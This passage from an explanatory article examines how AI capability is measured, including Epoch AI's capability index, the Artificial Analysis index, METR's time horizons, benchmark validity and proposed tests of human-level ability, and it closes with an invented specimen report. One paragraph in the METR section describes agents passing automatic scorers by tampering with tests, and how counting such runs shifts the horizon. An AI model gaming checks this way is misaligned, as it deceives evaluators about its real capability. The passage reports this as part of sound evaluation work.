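| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
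| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Capability, difficulty and slope are all unknown at the start. The only data are the benchmark scores, and a computer looks for the values that fit all of them best. Models that took more than one test provide the links. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1 and the easier one has a difficulty of 140:

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
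| A | 73% | not taken | 150 |
| B | not taken | 50% | 150 |
| C | 50% | 27% | 140 |

Model C scored 50% on the easier benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 140. It scored 27% on the harder benchmark, which according to the formula makes that benchmark 10 points harder, at 150. Model A is 10 points above the easier benchmark and Model B is level with the harder one, so both have a capability of 150, although they never took the same test and A's raw score is 23 percentage points higher. This result depends on Model C being typical. If C were unusually bad at the subject of the harder benchmark, that benchmark would look harder than it is and the estimate of B's capability would be too high.

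The real index has many more links. Epoch AI's *Overview* reports 41 benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, since a score near either end is a poor measure of how capable a model is. Epoch AI also publishes a range of plausible values for each model.

### Why a score of 150 isn't 15% more than 130

Ratios of ECI scores aren't meaningful because the scale's zero is arbitrary, like that of Celsius. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150 to put the scores in a convenient range, which makes GPT-5's score 15% higher. Scores of 30 and 50 would have fit the data equally well, and GPT-5's would then be 67% higher. The scale also has no maximum, like the Elo scale in chess that Epoch AI compares it to, so a score can't be converted into a percentage of the maximum.

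On any one benchmark, the 20-point difference multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. That factor is about 5 on WeirdML and 67 on ARC-AGI, so how much better GPT-5 is depends on the benchmark, even when the index fits perfectly.

A gain of 10 points also may not be the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that equal gains don't represent equal progress on any existing measure of AI, though he accepts that the order of the models is roughly right.

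### Where people would be on the scale

The equation works just as well for human test-takers. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a study by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, rebuilt the index and added nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts.

A single capability scale can't fit both people and models. Most people do nearly perfectly on puzzles like ARC-AGI and hardly better than guessing on GPQA's PhD-level science questions, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on the puzzles. If each test-taker has only one capability score, whoever is expected to do better on one benchmark is expected to do better on all of them. The researchers could use a single scale only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which removes much of the evidence that models are behind people.

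They then gave every test-taker four scores instead of one. These are the results for the end of August 2026, shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra:

| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and other visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous chemistry and biology | Above all nine groups |
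| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro and other long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and similar tests | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on the best models |

The science result mostly reflects how many facts the models can recall. Skilled generalists scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, worse than guessing, and specialists scored only 43% on the chemistry questions.

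The other comparisons are less certain. The average test-taker had about six scores, and 94% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had no score. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of their ten runs put the best models below average people on fluid intelligence. The placement of the human groups is therefore a rough estimate, but the reason for using several scales is solid because it follows from the opposite results on puzzles and science questions.

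### A weighted average whose tests keep changing

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a simpler index. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general.

The weights aren't the only choice that matters. On AA-Briefcase, a test built from business projects that last several weeks, models get an Elo rating, which comes partly from comparing their work in pairs. The company converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1:

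score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

The test counts for 15% of the index, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 index points. If the formula divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points. The divisor therefore acts as a second weight, although it isn't listed in the column of weights.

Artificial Analysis also replaces tests that become too easy, which can lower a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 of its index in June 2026 with 60 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but scored 50 on version 4.3 in September.

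A new version of the index can also change how two models compare. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces Artificial Analysis's first assessment, which rated Astra's performance on the index "similar" to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Version 4.3 put Astra six points ahead. About 2.3 of those points came from a harder set of programming and other computer tasks and a new test of business workflows.

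Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that by late November the leading models were tied at 62, with Claude Fable 5.2 ahead at its most expensive setting. Older models had led with 53 in September, but the index had also moved to version 5 since then, so the nine-point difference can't be read as nine points of progress.

The ECI handles new tests better than an average does. If every model does badly on a new benchmark, an average falls, whereas the ECI rates the benchmark as hard. But anyone can recalculate an average by hand and see which test caused a change.

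### The case for a single number

Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, which makes a single number a useful summary. Two 2024 studies that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, support this. If abilities were unrelated, a model's results on nine benchmarks would not help predict its result on a tenth, and the method behind the ECI would fail. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, used the resulting scale to estimate how fast algorithms are improving, and its estimates were consistent with earlier work.

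The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's study tested how well each version of the index predicts scores left out of the fit. The version with four abilities predicted them far better than the version with one, by about 1,000 on the study's measure of predictive accuracy, with an uncertainty of 33. The gap is this clear because the comparison included people, so it would probably be smaller for AI models alone, though not zero. The study cites an Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, as evidence that models differ from one another in more than one way.

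Those other differences can matter more to a user than the total. Mistral Large 4 scores 26.0 on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, but its category scores range from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work, according to a snapshot by the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka. Someone who chose it for scientific work because of its total would be relying on a number twice as high as its science score.

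Models with the same total can also have different strengths. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 in September, but Astra was better at terminal tasks and business workflows, while Fable was better at long business projects and scientific programming. Fable also cost more than twice as much per task. Astra scored six points higher than Sol, another OpenAI model, but Artificial Analysis noted that Sol's work on the long business projects was better presented.

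The general factor also describes only how models compare with one another. Suppose five models score 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% on a law exam, and 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 9.5% on a clock-reading test. The scores correlate perfectly, so one number per model predicts both results. If people score 90% on both tests, the best model is at 106% of human level in law and 11% in clock reading.

High correlations may also reflect progress over time more than the structure of ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age, but foot size would barely predict vocabulary in a group of ten-year-olds. Newer AI models likewise tend to be better at almost everything, so a sample that includes several generations will show strong correlations even if models from the same year have quite different strengths.

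A high aggregate score doesn't guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### How METR turns human hours into a score

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. This works because tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI too. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time a task took people strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

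METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times people on its tasks. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They get the same instructions as the AI and work as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person succeeds in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times, so it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

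Then an AI agent tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time t, which is equivalent to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one at the horizon. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

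### Five hours at 50%, half an hour at 80%

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's original suite is for a success rate of 50%. At 80% it was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two values are enough to calculate the rest of the curve, with β at about 0.58:

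| Required success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes (published) |
| 80% | 27 minutes (published) |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that reliability is the main problem with current AI. The lower rows of the table are more relevant for someone who can't check the work. METR notes that horizons at 50% and 80% have grown at similar rates. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The 90% and 95% values above have the same problem, since they depend on the curve keeping its shape where there is little data.

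How METR counts cheating can also change the horizon. An agent may satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task, for example by tampering with the test. METR searches for such runs, and people review the suspicious ones before it calculates the result. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at eight-hour tasks, of which 8 succeed without cheating, 4 pass by cheating and 8 fail. If cheating counts as success, the success rate is 60% and the horizon is above eight hours. If it counts as failure, the rate is 40% and the horizon is below eight hours. If the four cheating runs are left out, the rate is exactly 50% and the horizon is eight hours. With a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, the highest of these three horizons would be four times the lowest.

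### Errors in the human times

Witkin criticises METR in *Against the METR graph* for relying on a very small and biased sample of people, and argues that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers.

A reanalysis supports part of this criticism. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, since METR's times come only from people who succeeded.

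The growth rate is much more reliable. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, all the horizons are too, and the trend stays the same. An error that affects only long tasks could still distort the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data.

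However, equal proportional increases in time horizon may not mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

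### The 16-hour ceiling and real research work

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, its success curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and a few results can move that point a long way. This limit matters less at stricter thresholds, and Marcus argues that the same tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement at an 80% or 95% success rate.

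METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

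METR's older tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee could do in two hours, because someone who already knows a project would often be faster. When METR graded work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, the agents did substantially worse. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

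Internal OpenAI figures show how large the difference can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates from a logistic curve fitted to the two success rates, with about 2.8 and 5.7 hours taken as the middle of each range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take people 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
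| Success on tasks that take people 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon in October is far below the 16 hours that the best models had reached on METR's tasks by May. This implied horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% values are outside the range of the data, so they could be very inaccurate, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predict.

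Naam's title goes too far as a criticism of METR, which limits its claims to its own kind of task. His objection is stronger against forecasters who extend the chart to research in general. Even within OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

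## What a test of broad human-level capability would need to measure

OpenAI's agents do far better on some kinds of research task than on others, so their overall research score depends on how many tasks of each kind a test contains. A test of broad human-level capability has the same problem on a much larger scale. Its results could support a claim about human capability only if the test met the nine requirements below, and none of the tests described so far meets all of them.

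| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| A stated range of tasks and a rule for drawing tasks from it | Otherwise a high score may only reflect which tasks the makers chose |
| A stated group of people, with the full spread of their scores on the same tasks under comparable conditions | An average doesn't show how many people the system outperforms |
| One system throughout, with the same version and harness | The best results of several systems don't show what any one of them can do |
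| A minimum level for each ability | Strengths can hide a missing ability |
| Repeated attempts at each task | A system that succeeds once may fail the next time |
| Tests of learning after days or weeks | People carry what they learn into later work |
| Unfamiliar and unpublished tasks | A model may have seen published answers in training |
| Time and cost for both people and AI | A correct result can come too late or cost more than a person's work |
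| Evidence that scores predict performance elsewhere | Without it, the score describes only the test |

### Drawing tasks from a stated range

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks presented at six leading AI conferences up to 2024. Twenty-nine specialists recorded how each benchmark's makers defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored the answers and justified their conclusions.

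| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78% (but nearly half of these definitions are contested) |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32% |
| Drew at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

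These figures are approximate because the specialists often had to use their judgement. When two of them reviewed the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Even a large error in the figures would not change the main result, which is that most benchmarks lack random sampling or any estimate of uncertainty.

About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning their makers used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. The makers of a broad test would first have to list the kinds of task it should cover, such as those adults do at work and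 at home, and then draw some of each kind at random.

A task can also test something its makers didn't intend. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, so a model can reason correctly and still lose the mark because of a missing bracket. Bean and colleagues recommend testing skills like formatting separately and allowing retries.

Comparing results across tests is another way to check construct validity. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), if several mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for other abilities. General progress from one generation of models to the next can hide this difference.

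No list of tasks can be complete, so *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks by an agreed procedure. This also reduces contamination, since a model can't have memorised a task written after its training. But people have to take the new tasks too, or the human scores will come from an older version of the test.

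### Which adults the percentiles refer to

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, rate AI systems by how they compare with adults who have the relevant skill:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
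| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues rate the range of tasks a system can do separately from how well it performs them. They class AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a superhuman *narrow* system. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and similar models as general systems at level 1, because the models were competent at writing short essays and simple programs but not at most other tasks. A "competent AGI" would have to reach level 2 on most non-physical tasks. These ratings are rough because they deliberately proposed no benchmark of their own.

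The phrase "skilled adults" makes the standard stricter than it sounds. If one adult in ten could program, a system that matched the median programmer would be at about the 95th percentile of all adults. The comparison group also changes from task to task, so level 2 in programming and level 2 in reading are measured against different groups of people.

Google DeepMind's newer framework would compare AI with the same group of people on every ability. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would do the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The system's result for each ability would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms. Using a single group makes the abilities easier to compare, but an employer would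 still want to know how the system compares with people trained for the job.

Percentiles don't require a ratio scale, because testers only have to rank the scores, and adding easy questions doesn't change the ranking.

Percentile ranks can mislead when most people get almost the same score. If 85% of adults read all 20 clocks in a test correctly, a system that misreads only one is at the 15th percentile at best. A report should therefore include raw scores as well.

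Estimating percentiles also requires far more people than most human baselines include. For a system near the median, sampling alone gives the estimated percentile a margin of error of about five percentage points with 400 people and about ten with 100.

### A minimum for each of ten abilities

Burnell and colleagues start with eight basic abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (including knowing the limits of one's own knowledge) and executive functions (including planning and resisting impulses). They add two abilities that combine several of these, problem solving and social cognition.

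They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten abilities to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. This is a hypothesis, and they say researchers still have to show how each ability relates to practical work. It is plausible, since a system that can't plan will probably struggle with long projects however much it knows.

Morris and colleagues expect the pass mark for a general system to be a very high percentage of the tasks, but probably not 100%, because people can't do everything either. A system that fails 5% of tasks scattered across the whole test may still be broadly capable. But if all its failures are in long-term memory, it has the kind of gap that *A Definition of AGI* found in GPT-5, which scored 57% overall. A test could set both a pass mark for the total and a minimum for each ability.

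A test of what ordinary people can do would need to set its minimum score for each ability below the human median. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median on all ten abilities can match at least half of the human sample. That is true for each ability separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, one in eleven would be. Requiring at least a median score on every ability would therefore exclude most of the adults in the sample.

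Burnell and colleagues have worked out the list of abilities and the test procedure, but the profiles in their paper are for three hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a Kaggle hackathon to build the missing tests. Burnell and colleagues want these tests to be private, with an independent organisation checking both the tasks and the results.

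### Repeated attempts and a second test a week later

An AI system can give very different results when it repeats the same task, especially if the task has many steps. Suppose two systems average an 80% success rate. One always solves the same 80% of the tasks, and the other has an 80% chance on every task. If each system attempts every task five times, the first will succeed all five times on 80% of the tasks, but the second on only about 33%. The first is much easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks to do themselves.

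People remember tasks they have already done, so a fair comparison needs several equivalent versions of each task. People also get tired over a long session, but testers can reduce fatigue with breaks.

A test of learning needs to last for days. For example, testers could teach people and AI an invented filing system on Monday, change one of its rules on Wednesday, and have them use it the following Monday after other work. The changed rule matters because Burnell and colleagues count discarding outdated information as part of memory. They also include remembering to do something later, such as sending a form on Friday without a reminder. The people's results would show how much forgetting is normal for humans.

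The system has to stay the same during that week, apart from what it learns. If the company installs a new model on Thursday, the final test is weak evidence of whether the original one remembered anything. The harness has to stay the same too, since it made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose how the parts work. But a better harness then makes the same model look more intelligent, which they compare to calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

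Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a separate ability, but they want testers to measure it for every ability. A system that fixes a software bug in one minute is more useful than a system that takes six hours. The measured time should include failed attempts and any time people would normally have to spend checking the results.

### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to predict results outside a test, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They rate each question by how much it requires of 18 things, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. The ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Each level has a written description and three example questions.

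GPT-4o applied these scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings closely matched the joint ratings that five people agreed on for a sample of the questions. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

An ability measured this way depends much less on the mix of questions than a percentage does. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of one set of science questions correctly, and its ability in that area was 4.3. Adding many more copies of the hardest questions would lower the model's percentage to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

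The scales can also explain why one model gets such different scores for "reasoning". In the version that appeared in the journal Nature, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small DeepSeek model with abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales:

| Benchmark | Model's score | What the questions require |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Little reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning |
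| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning at levels around 4 and 5 |

The researchers trained a separate program on the question ratings and the model's past results to predict whether the model would answer a particular question correctly. They then paired questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, and checked how often the program had given the first a higher chance of success. The program ranked the pairs correctly 84% of the time on familiar kinds of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. Using a benchmark average would be no better than a coin toss, at 50%, because it gives every question the same chance.

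On new benchmarks, the predicted chances of success also differed from the actual success rates by only about four percentage points on average. The main alternative to the program, a language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions, did equally well on familiar tasks but much worse on new benchmarks.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for a wider audience, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. That number probably comes from GPT-4o's result on familiar tasks, where the program ranked 88% of pairs correctly, which is different from getting 88% of individual predictions right.

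This is good evidence that ability profiles carry over from one benchmark to another, but it doesn't show that they predict performance at work. All the questions were text, and only about 300 of them were useful for measuring social understanding. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly, so few questions were hard enough to test the best models.

The scales also don't show how models compare with people, because the five people rated the questions and didn't take the test. Giving the test to a representative sample of people would add that comparison. To check whether a system's profile predicts how well it does at work, researchers could use the profile to forecast which projects the system will complete on a benchmark like the Remote Labor Index, publish the forecast, and then run the projects. Burnell and colleagues also recommend that a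 company test a system on the actual work before relying on it, however good its profile is.

### Physical skills and tools

Alan Thompson includes physical skills in his definition of AGI, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out. Morris and colleagues say physical skills make a system more general but aren't necessary for AGI. They accept that a system may need a body to acquire some knowledge of the world. If so, a system without that knowledge should score lower on the cognitive tests, and a separate requirement for a body would be unnecessary.

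Burnell and colleagues list control of a body or robot as part of generation, but they don't cover touch and smell in detail. They argue that it is unclear how important these senses are for intelligent behaviour, though touch and smell could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking. The simplest solution is to test physical skills separately and state which skills the claim covers. A system that passes only the mental part could be described as human-level in cognitive tasks, but "human capability" without a qualifier also includes physical tasks such as making a bed.

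Whether to allow tools depends on what a task is supposed to measure. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz no longer tests its memory. But almost nobody writes a market report without a search engine, so banning one would make a report-writing task unrealistic. Burnell and colleagues would decide case by case and give people the same tools as the AI system.

Giving people and AI systems the same tools doesn't always make the comparison fair, because the people also need to know how to use them. A programming language is little help to someone who can't program, while an AI system may use it on every task. Running the test with and without tools would show how much the result depends on them.

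Morris and colleagues leave the question open, but suggest choosing the comparison that matters in practice. For example, they would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative.

### Comparing AI with people or testing them together

Human level may be a poor target for systems with uneven abilities. By the time a system's weakest ability reaches the human median, its strongest may be far beyond anyone's, so the system may never resemble an average person. Some human abilities may also be unsuitable measures of AI. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed not very informative for AI, although these account for 20 of the 100 points in "A Definition of AGI". AI systems also have abilities that people lack, such as generating images directly.

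Comparing AI systems with humans is still useful when the question is about people. Schools, jobs and laws are designed around roughly human abilities, and anyone considering giving a person's whole role to an AI system needs to know whether it lacks any of them. For a single task, Zhou and colleagues' comparison of the task's demands with the system's abilities is more informative, because how the system compares with people at other tasks doesn't matter.

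Some researchers want to measure what people and AI achieve together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson call such tests centaur evaluations in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*. They argue that joint tests would encourage developers to build AI that helps people instead of replacing them, and can be harder and more realistic than current tests. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, also object that testing AI alone for superhuman performance implicitly makes replacing people the goal.

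The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises a centaur evaluation as

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

where Y is the performance that people achieve with model i, K is the amount of computation and L is the number of minutes of human time. The best model can change as L increases. For example, Model A might score 70 alone and 75 with ten minutes of human help, while Model B scores 60 alone and 85 with the same help because its reasoning is easier to check. A test without people would choose the wrong model for an office where staff review everything.

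Centaur evaluations are expensive because every test of a new model needs human participants. Researchers don't yet have simulated users they trust to replace those participants. The results also depend on the participants' skill and how much they have practiced with AI.

The argument that benchmarks push developers towards automation is only partly convincing. Companies do compete for high scores, but they would have commercial reasons to automate work even if every benchmark tested people and AI working together. A joint score also can't show how close an AI system comes to human level on its own. Testing people alone, AI alone and both together would measure what AI can do by itself and what people can do with it, and would reveal cases where the two together do worse than the person or the AI alone.

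### A specimen report

The following report is for an invented system called Halden 2. The testers set a demanding minimum in advance, the 50th percentile, and required the whole 95% interval to be above it.

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| System | One version of Halden 2, with the same harness and settings throughout |
| Tools | A calculator and a text editor for both people and AI, with no internet access |
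| People | 400 adults with at least an upper secondary education, representative of such adults in one country |
| Tasks | 160 unpublished tasks, with 20 for each tested ability, drawn at random from a published list of task types |
| Attempts | The system did five equivalent versions of each task; people did one, and the percentiles use that version |
| Typical time and cost per task | System: 3 minutes and $0.80; people: 12 minutes and $4 |

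| Ability | Percentile among the 400 adults (95% interval) | Tasks solved on all five attempts | Minimum met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 38 (31–45) | 45% | No |
| Generation of text and speech | 91 (86–95) | 85% | Yes |
| Attention | 56 (47–65) | 55% | Uncertain |
| Learning on the same day | 62 (54–70) | 50% | Yes |
| Memory after seven days | 7 (4–12) | 5% | No |
| Reasoning | 94 (90–97) | 75% | Yes |
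| Metacognition | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |
| Executive functions | 58 (51–66) | 40% | Yes |
| Problem solving | 88 (83–92) | 65% | Yes |
| Social cognition | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |
| Movement and touch | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |

Halden 2 met the minimum on five of the eight tested abilities and missed it on two, and the result for attention was uncertain. Before trying the system on 120 real office assignments, the testers used these results to predict that it would complete 54 of them. It completed 46, and most of the unexpected failures were on assignments that depended on instructions from an earlier day.
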